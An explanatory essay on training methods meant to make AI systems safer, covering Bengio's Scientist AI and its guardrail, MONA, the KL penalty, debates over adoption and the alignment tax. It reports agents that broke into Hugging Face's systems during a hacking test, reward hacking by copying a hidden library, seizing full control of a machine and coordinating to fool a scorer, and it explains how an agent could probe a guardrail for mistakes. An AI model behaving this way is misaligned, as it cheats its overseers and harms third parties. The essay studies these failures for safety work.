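If an agent has 100 ways to earn reward it doesn't deserve and its designers penalise 99 of them, a perfect maximiser will use the hundredth. The general argument for clean-slate objectives is that terms added to a reward function have to anticipate what the optimiser will find, and a better optimiser finds more of what the designers missed.

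Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, think the problem is more fundamental than missed exploits. Changing the goal does not solve it, because almost any goal gives an agent reason to preserve itself and seek power. Training from human feedback rewards answers for their effect on the people or models that rate them, so it favours answers that steer the rater. Even before reinforcement learning, a model that learns to imitate human text may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. They call the resulting goal-directed behaviour, which no designer specified, "implicit agency".

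In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio applied this explanation to recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks and tried to avoid detection. He expects such behaviour to become more severe as models improve, unless developers change the principles used to train them. He presents these explanations as hypotheses.

The incidents show that the training methods in use did not prevent serious misbehaviour, but they don't rule out that an added term could have. MONA removes one of the incentives Bengio objects to while keeping an ordinary reinforcement learning loop, though how an answer affects its judge still shapes the training. Bengio and his co-authors want to remove that influence as well.

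### What Scientist AI would learn

Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI in the 2025 paper, and the 2026 paper gives its core, the Predictor, a mathematical form. Both papers come from a programme that Bengio now leads at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal. The Predictor takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from starting with a broad prior over explanations of the world, weighted towards shorter ones, and updating it on a fixed dataset.

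The training data needs a new format, because a web page stating that a drug works is mainly evidence that someone made that claim. A program would rewrite most of the training text as records of who claimed what, where and when. It would record only direct measurements, the outputs of computations and proven statements as facts. Bengio and colleagues call this epistemic contextualization.

Suppose a drug has a 20% prior chance of working. Its seller has a 95% chance of saying it works if it does, and a 90% chance of saying so if it doesn't. A model that imitates sellers learns to write "it works" 91% of the time. Under Bayes' rule, the same claim is only weak evidence, and raises the probability that the drug works from 20% to 21%. If an independent trial is then positive, as happens for 80% of drugs that work and 5% of those that don't, the probability rises to 81%.

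To learn this way, the Predictor has to estimate facts that the dataset never states directly. A second trained model, the Explainer, proposes statements that might explain a record. When the record is a claim, the proposals must include whether the claim is true. The Predictor assigns probabilities to these statements, and training adjusts those probabilities according to how well they account for the data and whether they agree with one another. One hidden fact, such as whether the drug works, can help explain many records, so Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to favour factual explanations over memorising what each group of people tends to say. They treat this as an assumption that experiments still have to check.

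The Explainer also helps after training. The Predictor can answer a hard question at once, or it can average over the Explainer's proposals. The two answers should satisfy the law of total probability:

P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X | z),

where the sum runs over the possible values of the proposed explanation z. Suppose the Predictor says directly that a project has a 70% chance of finishing on time. It also gives a 40% chance that a key part arrives early, a 90% chance of finishing on time if it does, and a 30% chance if it doesn't. The second route gives 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 54%, so at least one of its estimates is wrong, and training would penalise the mismatch.

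*Latent Coherence* (October 2026) tests whether current frontier models obey this law without special training. Earlier work gave reason to doubt that they do, because it found that language models' probabilities break simpler rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1. A model could still pass the test with estimates that are consistent with one another but all wrong.

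The training objective is a loss J that is zero when the Predictor matches the posterior on every question and positive otherwise. In one sense, the Predictor still maximises a quantity, −J. Unlike a reinforcement learning reward, J depends on a prior and a dataset that the Predictor's answers cannot change. Bengio and colleagues do not specify a formula for J, and they give requirements for rewriting the data but no finished algorithm.

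### Keeping consequences out of training

Training for accuracy can create an incentive to influence events if forecasts affect what they predict. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the Predictor publishes a forecast of 5%, but a 99% chance if it publishes 99%, because that forecast would cause a run on the bank. Either forecast would be accurate once published. Under the usual logarithmic score, the average penalty is 0.20 for the first forecast and only 0.06 for the second, because the outcome is more certain. A developer who compared versions of the Predictor by their scores in deployment and kept the best would therefore favour one that causes the run.

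Bengio and colleagues forbid this kind of selection. The loss, the updates and the choice of which version to keep may not depend on what happens, or is likely to happen, when the Predictor's answers are released. The Predictor still learns to forecast consequences, including those of its own forecasts. Developers may later use what happened to the bank as ordinary data in a new training run, but not to reward the version that made the forecast. When several forecasts would each prove accurate, a separate piece of code that people can inspect chooses among them, and it could choose the 5% forecast.

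Bengio and colleagues also state a formal requirement based on symmetry. Training must treat the original Predictor and a relabelled one alike under any relabelling of future events that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. The ideal posterior has a matching symmetry in its answers. In a simplified version of their example, a point moves left or right along a line, and published forecasts influence its direction. A predictor with the symmetry can't steer the point towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to pull equally towards −5. It could still steer the point towards 0, which is its own mirror image, so the symmetry rules out only some kinds of steering. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that the training requirement is hard to verify from a system's behaviour.

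### Using the Predictor as a guardrail

In the 2026 conference talk *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, Bengio suggested that an existing agent could keep acting while the Predictor checks its proposals. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes installing a software patch. The guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the agent installs the patch and if it doesn't. It blocks the patch if installing it would raise the log odds of harm by more than a threshold α.

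With α = 1, the check blocks a patch that raises the chance of harm from 0.1% to 1%, because the log odds rise by 2.3. It allows a patch that raises the chance to 0.15%, because the log odds rise by only 0.4. But ten such patches could raise the chance to about 5.5% if their effects compound. A long task can therefore pass every check and still be unsafe, and Bengio and colleagues say developers must establish separately that the whole sequence is safe.

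People also have to describe the harm in words and provide a safe alternative for when the guardrail blocks an action. The 2026 analysis assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which it may not be for an agent halfway through treating a patient. *AI Safety* therefore treats the Predictor as one layer in a wider system with independent verification and operational controls.

### The safety theorem and its assumptions

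No training run will match the posterior exactly, so Bengio and colleagues ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous Predictor on the way there. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log odds of a chosen harm above a set limit, as judged by the ideal posterior. They sort Predictors into bands with similar values of the loss J and define two numbers. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the networks' parameters are random, before training. C is the most by which training can multiply that share within a band. Then at every step of training

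probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

The theorem holds because, after training, the dangerous share in each band is at most C × R, so the average over all bands is too. If R were one in a trillion and C were a million, the risk would be at most one in a million. The bound is useful only if R and C are small enough, and the theorem doesn't establish that they are.

The argument for a small R is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users. The guardrail would have to miss 100 dangerous messages per user. If it had an independent 1% chance of missing each message, the chance of missing all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000).

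Bengio and colleagues call this figure illustrative and say that the theorem does not assume independence. But without independence, the figure gives little reason for confidence. A Predictor that had learned to rate warm, flattering messages as safe could miss all 10,000 because of that one error. They accept that such a systematic error would count as dangerous, and they expect it to be rare.

The argument for a small C is that nothing in training favours the dangerous Predictors. This rules out the most obvious cause of a large C, but C could still be large by accident. Training produces networks whose errors have a common structure, whereas a random network's errors may have none, so training could greatly increase the share of dangerous Predictors without any signal that favours harm. Nobody can calculate R or C directly for a realistic network. Researchers could refute the claim that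 R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors within a band, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

A simpler result doesn't need C. As computation increases, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so if the posterior is safe behind the guardrail, the system becomes safe in the limit. This doesn't guarantee safety at any particular stopping point. Both results define danger using the posterior rather than the actual world. If the dataset contains no sign of a hazard, an honest Predictor can miss it, and Bengio and colleagues exclude such honest mistakes from their guarantee.

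### Goals inside the Predictor

A network might develop goals that nobody rewarded, because planning towards a goal happened to help it make predictions. Safety researchers call such a planner an inner optimiser. It could answer nearly every question honestly and lie only when a lie would let a harmful plan through.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the loss would penalise lies about safety, because they would differ from the posterior, and would never reward the harm those lies would make possible. The Predictor would also keep no memory between questions. The Explainer would have to express its reasons as statements with mutually consistent probabilities, which makes a false argument harder to sustain.

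These measures would help, but the lack of memory offers less protection than it seems to. The same network answers every question, so a fixed bias towards underrating one kind of danger would produce consistent errors even without memory. The loss penalises such errors only in proportion to how often that danger comes up in training questions, so the design requires training to give significant weight to questions about safety.

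A network's stated reasons also may not reveal everything it has learned. Getting a model's answers to reflect what it has learned, rather than what sounds plausible, is a long-standing problem called eliciting latent knowledge. Bengio and colleagues say they have only partly solved it, since some internal representations may not be expressible in language.

### Agents built on an honest Predictor

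An honest Predictor can be part of a dishonest system. Someone could write a program that uses it to estimate how likely each of a million plans is to achieve a goal, then carries out the most promising one. The program would be a maximiser, even though the Predictor was never trained on a reward. The 2025 paper says one of the main uses of Scientist AI is helping people build smarter AI systems more safely, so its designers expect it to contribute to agents.

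They reply that the goal would then be in code that people can read, and that the guardrail would check each action. That is better than a goal hidden in a network's weights. But the safety theorem doesn't cover agents built on top of the Predictor, misuse, or deliberately misleading questions.

The guardrail also produces a score, and an agent can search for its mistakes. If it wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000 and its errors are independent, an agent that submits 10,000 different harmful plans has about a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. The same arithmetic applies to the exploit in best-of-n sampling. Training the agent to get its plans approved would be worse, because the guardrail's verdict would become a proxy reward. A developer who adds Scientist AI to an existing reinforcement learning loop in this way brings back the problem it was designed to avoid. Keeping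 the verdict out of the agent's reward and limiting the agent's attempts would reduce the risk.

### Performance, experiments and reuse

Critics may also doubt that a system without goals could compete with agents that run experiments, use tools and learn from the results. Bengio and colleagues answer that separate code can do the searching and tool use and feed the results to the Predictor as evidence. They also argue that the Predictor would lose none of a language model's predictive ability, because a good enough Predictor could estimate how likely each possible next word is in any text, using the same kind of network, data and computing power. They describe this as an engineering requirement that they haven't tested. Even if it is met, rewriting the data and averaging over explanations would take extra resources, and predicting text well doesn't show that the system could match an agent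 trained for months on long tasks.

The 2026 paper contains no experiments, and LawZero has not published a demonstration at the scale of the leading models. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia to train and evaluate the core components of Scientist AI at scale. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio planned at LawZero's launch to demonstrate the method with open-source models and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a larger version. He said that a guardrail has to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. If so, success with a small model would not show whether the method works at the scale needed to monitor the leading models.

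In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio presented honesty as something developers could achieve mainly by changing the training objective. The requirements in the paper suggest that developers could reuse much of the existing infrastructure, but not all of it.

| Existing component | Could Scientist AI reuse it? |
|---|---|
| Network designs and computing hardware | Yes, in principle |
| Training text | Yes, after a program has separated claims from facts |
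| Pretrained language models | For experiments, but not for the Predictor that the safety argument describes |
| Reinforcement learning on the results of actions | Not for the Predictor |
| Existing agents | Yes, behind the guardrail, but outside the safety theorem |

The third row matters most for cost. Bengio and colleagues exclude pretrained language models as a starting point because their argument relies on a Predictor that has learned only from the rewritten data. Developers would therefore have to repeat pretraining, the most expensive stage of training, before the argument applied to their system. Bengio and colleagues suggest a cheaper first test: fine-tuning an existing language model with the new objective and data. The model might keep habits it learned from imitating people, but the test could show whether the objective makes its answers more accurate and honest.

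## Which changes were adopted, and why

A developer would have to repeat pretraining to adopt Scientist AI, but only add a sentence to a prompt to adopt inoculation prompting. If compatibility alone decided what developers use, proposals that require smaller changes would be more common. The table compares the main proposals. Companies publish little about how they train their leading models, so a proposal marked "unknown" in the last column may still be in use.

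| Change | Code changed | Optimum changed? | Property it is meant to remove | Main cost | Known use by developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | One term and a frozen copy of the model | Yes | Collapse onto one answer, some reward hacking | Slower learning, tuning | Common in training from human feedback, often dropped elsewhere |
| Chi-squared penalty | One term and an extra network | Yes | Reward hacking in unfamiliar states | Narrow range of good settings | Unknown |
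| Gradient regularization | The update step | No | Reward hacking | A second gradient for each update | Unknown |
| DPO | New training code | No, in the ideal case | None | No check on new responses | Popular, but current use at leading companies unknown |
| SafeDPO | A function that edits DPO's data | Yes | Unsafe responses | More refusals of harmless requests | Unknown |
| MONA | A few lines | Yes | Multi-step reward hacking | An approval for every step | Unknown |
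| DReST | Reward function and repeated prompts | Yes, for run length | Resistance to shutdown | Agents that won't work to get time they need | Unknown |
| Trait training | None, only data and grading | Only on the new prompts | Dishonesty and other bad habits | Writing conversations and rubrics, more refusals | OpenAI tested it, wider use unknown |
| Inoculation prompting | A sentence in the prompt | No | Spread of bad behaviour from reward hacking | The hacks remain | Anthropic, in production |
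| Confession training | A second output and its grader | Not for the answers | Concealment of misbehaviour | Extra generation and grading | OpenAI tested it, wider use unknown |
| Quantilizer | Selection replaces repeated updates | Yes | Extreme optimisation | Rare good plans stay rare | Best-of-n, an approximation, is in use |
| Scientist AI | New objective, data format and pretraining | Yes | Rewards for the effects of answers | Repeating pretraining | Nobody has built it in full |

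Inoculation prompting is the best example for the argument that safety methods should fit existing training loops, since it adds almost no overhead and Anthropic uses it. DPO is a counterexample. It spread even though it needed new training code, because it was simpler and took less compute than the loop it replaced. MONA takes only a few lines to add, but its developers advised against using it on the systems of early 2025, so fitting the loop doesn't by itself give developers a reason to use a method.

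### How the KL penalty came and went

The KL penalty has the longest history of any change in the table and is still standard in training from human feedback. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents it as a typical part of the objective.

Engineers used to put a lot of effort into setting β, the coefficient on the divergence penalty. Lambert's *Lecture 10* recounts that the first project to train language models on human feedback chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β. Whenever the divergence was 20% or more above the target, the controller raised β by 2% per update, enough to double it in about 35 updates. A widely used training library has since deleted its version of this controller, and most projects now set a small fixed β or omit the penalty.

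Two open projects explained in 2025 why they left the KL penalty out of reasoning training. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained models of up to 32 billion parameters with plain PPO and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. In runs of a 7-billion-parameter model with and without KL terms, the run without them was the most stable and had the best average on three mathematics and science benchmarks. The KL terms slowed learning, used computing power and added a setting to tune. Each training step produced 64 responses to each of 128 prompts, so a frozen reference model would have had to process 8,192 responses per step.

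*DAPO* dropped the penalty so that the policy could move far from its starting point, but did not measure the effect of this decision separately. It credits five other changes with raising the score on a mathematics competition from 30 to 50.

These teams had a good reason to think the penalty was no longer needed. It was meant to protect against errors in a learned reward model, and a program that compares an answer with the correct one makes far fewer errors. Lambert similarly argues that rewards a program can verify are much less prone to overoptimization. But neither project tested whether the penalty had any other safety benefit. Hu and colleagues chose by benchmark scores and training stability, which would rule out a safety term that lowers those scores even if it has other benefits.

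The practice has since spread to models that use tools. According to Lambert, GLM-5's developers removed the penalty to speed up learning, and the Kimi models from K2 to K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference policy. Lambert also worked on TMax, a training recipe for agents that operate a computer's command line. In that work, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the team set β to zero.

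Regularization is coming back, this time to limit the effects of mismatches between the policy that generates responses and the one being trained. In long runs with tools, the generation and training software can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, and responses may come from a policy that is several updates old. In TMax, training became less stable when episodes had more than 10 turns, but not when they had fewer than five. Newer recipes therefore ignore tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the two policies.

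*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that a training loop can depend heavily on limiting how far the model moves from the policy that just generated the responses. In its tests on models trained from scratch, with a reward only at the end of each episode, GRPO got worse as training went on unless the loss included a KL term penalizing that distance.

Such a term can keep training stable without keeping the model near a trusted starting point, because its reference moves with the policy. By the earlier formula for reference resets, if every round reached its optimum, 1,000 rounds with β = 0.04 and a fresh reference each time would produce the same policy as one fixed penalty with β = 0.00004. Developers have kept the regularization that helps a run succeed, but it no longer ties the policy to a model they had already examined.

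Compatibility made the KL penalty easy to add and to remove, since a developer can switch it off by setting one number to zero. With DPO, a developer can weaken the restraint but can't remove it, because at β = 0 the loss is the same for every policy and the model learns nothing. MONA would be as easy to remove as the KL penalty, since restoring credit for later rewards takes a few lines of code. If the original reward is faulty, restoring that credit will probably raise the measured reward.

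### Would laboratories adopt these methods anyway?

Fabien Roger and Rohin Shah debated this question in early 2025, in comments on a call for safety research proposals from the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Shah, who had worked on MONA, thought the call included too little on building systems that do what their developers intend. He wanted people to work on MONA and on making it competitive with ordinary training.

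Roger, also a safety researcher, doubted that this work would change what laboratories do. He argued that if such a technique makes models more capable, capability researchers will adopt it without help because the idea is easy to find. If it doesn't, laboratories will refuse it because the case that it reduces risk is weak. He stated this with low confidence and later added that he had been at least somewhat wrong.

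Roger also described kinds of work his objection wouldn't apply to. One is a technique that has good safety properties and doesn't reduce performance, but is so hard to get working that capability researchers wouldn't bother with it. He thought gradient routing might qualify. Another is a demonstration that leaving out a simple precaution leads to very bad results in realistic conditions.

Shah replied that a laboratory could use MONA in production almost immediately. His team had found it about as hard to run as ordinary reinforcement learning, though he acknowledged that defining good approvals would be harder in a real deployment than in their experiments. He also agreed that nobody had a reason to use it yet, because it has a downside and ordinary methods were producing good enough behaviour.

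They disagreed mainly about what happens when those methods stop being good enough. Roger expected that developers who ran into problems from long-horizon training would shorten the horizon. Shah thought they might not recognise the cause. In his example, ordinary training produces a coding agent that leaves out error checks to make its programs faster. The programs later fail, and the developers blame the failures on how hard it is to anticipate everything. An agent trained with MONA might write code with fewer bugs, and the developers could measure that improvement without having diagnosed the original problem.

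Roger found this plausible, and expected it to become more plausible once such failures appeared in deployed products. He still thought hidden long-term reward hacking was unlikely in the systems that laboratories would use to speed up safety research. He would have advised them to spend their safety budget on other measures, such as using weaker models where possible.

Shah's strongest argument was that a laboratory that first tries MONA when it is already in trouble will do it badly, because nobody will have learned how to supply approvals that let the model perform well. He considered how to supply such approvals by far the biggest open question about the method, and didn't think anyone had tried to answer it. The MONA experiments support his argument, since the hacking came back when the team automated approval in the loan task. A laboratory in a hurry could easily make the same choice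 and conclude that MONA doesn't work.

The later history of inoculation prompting counts against the simple form of Roger's argument. Anthropic adopted the method even though it doesn't make a model a better programmer. It probably helped that the method requires almost nothing of developers, and that Anthropic had found in its own experiments that reward hacking led to much worse behaviour. That finding is close to the kind of demonstration Roger said would change his mind. No one has given such a demonstration for MONA on a realistic task, and MONA requires much more of developers.

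### The alignment tax

Both men relied on the idea of an alignment tax, which is the performance, compute or effort that a developer gives up to make a system safer. For MONA, most of the tax is the work of supplying approvals. For other methods, the size of the tax depends on how much safety the developer wants. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that training for more steps before each reference reset gave a better trade-off between gold reward and KL distance. A developer who trained for fewer steps between resets to save compute would lose some of that benefit.

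*The case for a negative alignment tax*, an online essay from 2024, argues that the alignment tax can be negative, meaning that a safety method makes a system more capable. Competition would then push developers towards that method. The main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes models less toxic and more useful, so even companies with little interest in safety adopted it. The essay cites a 2022 Anthropic study in which models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters lost some capability from this training, while larger ones gained.

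Whether an alignment tax is negative depends on what the developer would otherwise have built. Suppose a raw language model completes 40% of users' requests, 73% after training for helpfulness alone, and 70% after training for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The tax of the combined training is minus 30 points relative to the raw model and plus 3 points relative to the helpful-only model.

One commenter on the essay made essentially this objection, arguing that the gain comes from rewarding helpfulness and that raters who ignored harm would probably produce a model at least as capable, without the refusals that users complain about. The essay's reply was that the method, as companies use it, improves helpfulness and harmlessness together. That fairly describes why the method spread, but a company deciding whether to keep the harmlessness training needs the comparison with a model trained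 only for helpfulness.

Another commenter objected that money spent on a safety method could have bought more capability elsewhere. If $1 million of safety training raises a benchmark by two points and $1 million of ordinary training raises it by five, choosing safety gives up three points. A third commenter pointed out that safety research can raise the average usefulness of AI while the easiest powerful system to build is still dangerous. The authors accepted this and said they valued only techniques in which the safety property itself produces the gain in capability.

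Among the methods in the table, trait training comes closest to having a negative tax, because the trait-trained model also did better at software engineering. If other teams repeat that result, developers will have a commercial reason to use the data, but also to keep only the part that helps with coding. A method with a negative tax may therefore be adopted without its safety benefit, unless the features that produce that benefit also improve performance.

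### Was existing training good enough?

People who argued for waiting assumed that ordinary training produced acceptable behaviour and that developers could patch the exceptions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, traces part of the cause to reinforcement learning.

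OpenAI reviewed the reasoning the models wrote during training and found that cheating had increased over the runs that contributed to the incident. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw that let it write files where the original was stored, used the flaw to access the original, and copied it. The copy earned a positive reward, which reinforced the behaviour.

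In another case, an agent had to set the time on a social media post through an interface with no way to do so. It explored its environment, gave itself full control of the machine, and changed the time. Training rewarded that too. This kind of probing became more frequent during one of the runs.

The report also names other causes. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (about 22%) that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to join the discussion. OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents all at once.

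In its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, agrees with OpenAI about the impossible tasks but describes the agents' motive differently. OpenAI writes that the agents wanted to steal solutions, while METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. In either case, they were pursuing the score rather than the task. METR did not examine the earlier training, so the claim that training reinforced this behaviour rests on OpenAI's own review.

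If that review is right, the incident considerably weakens the premise for agents that work for long periods. OpenAI says it had patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it observed. Models still learned to break out of their environments from the ones it missed, some of which it identified only in retrospect. Verified rewards didn't prevent this either, because a program can compare a copied library with the original perfectly and still reward the theft.

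Copying the library was also multi-step reward hacking, since breaking into the storage location earned nothing until the agent submitted the copy. Under MONA, that later reward would not have reinforced the break-in. Only an overseer's approval could have done that, and an overseer who had looked at what the agent was doing seems unlikely to have approved. This makes MONA more attractive than it was in early 2025, but no one has tested it on tasks like these.

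Some of the evidence favours simpler remedies. Removing impossible tasks would have taken away much of the motive. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the software and standing instructions of its products. Ordinary training plus those controls may therefore still be good enough for many users. But developers also run models without those controls, as OpenAI did here, and safety then depends more on the model's own training.

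### What automated researchers try first

AI systems may soon choose many of the safety methods that developers consider. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), a project for a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave this job to agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, ran it and used the score to choose the next one. Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on each of ten problems, including deception, flattery and reward hacking.

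The agents trained small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and each method got about 30 minutes on a single GPU. For all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. On the seven problems for which experienced researchers had submitted ideas, the best automated method beat the best human one, though the researchers could not revise theirs.

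Of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed, 56% used supervised fine-tuning and 28% used preference optimization such as DPO. Reinforcement learning was rare, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the limit on computing time. To preserve the model's existing abilities, 63% of the methods added either a KL penalty towards the original model or a sample of ordinary training data. Teams training reasoning models had discarded the KL penalty, but it was useful here because the agents lost their score if the model became much less capable.

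Such a search does favour compatible methods, but mostly those that add a short stage to a finished model, such as supervised fine-tuning and DPO, rather than drop-in changes to an existing reinforcement learning loop. A finished model is the easiest place to add anything. A 30-minute budget leaves little room for MONA, which matters only over long episodes, and none for Scientist AI, which has to start before pretraining. The agents also followed published work. For flattery, 98% of their methods used the same approach, and for power-seeking, 95% used preference optimization.

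Human researchers adapt their ideas to existing loops too. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* presents a theory that allows many ways of measuring how far the true reward might differ from the proxy. Its training algorithm uses only one of them, because that one gives a correction that a loop can calculate from sampled responses. The algorithm therefore needs very little new GRPO code, but the existing loop partly determined which version of the objective was tried.

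The capability checks in Chen and colleagues' study also allowed some alignment tax. A method failed only if its score dropped by a statistically clear margin, roughly 11 to 13 points on these small tests. Instruction-following scores fell on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. In a longer experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring method scored more than twice as high on safety as the best accepted method, but it failed a check for wrongly refusing harmless requests.

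The search narrowed further when Chen and colleagues moved to a production-grade model. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Opus 4.8, and to keep each attempt quick and cheap, they allowed it to create training data but not new training methods. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 brought the model to an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model, using only about 2,400 examples. This is an impressive result for good data, but the experiment didn't test whether a new objective would have done better, because the rules excluded new training methods.

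They did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is where OpenAI says its agents learned to cheat. They also warn that some failures may appear only when an agent works for days. If each test took two days, an automated researcher with 48 hours could try only one idea. Under the 30-minute limit, the teams tried about 150 ideas for each problem. Unless someone sets aside a budget for slow experiments, a search like this will keep improving the changes that are quickest to test.
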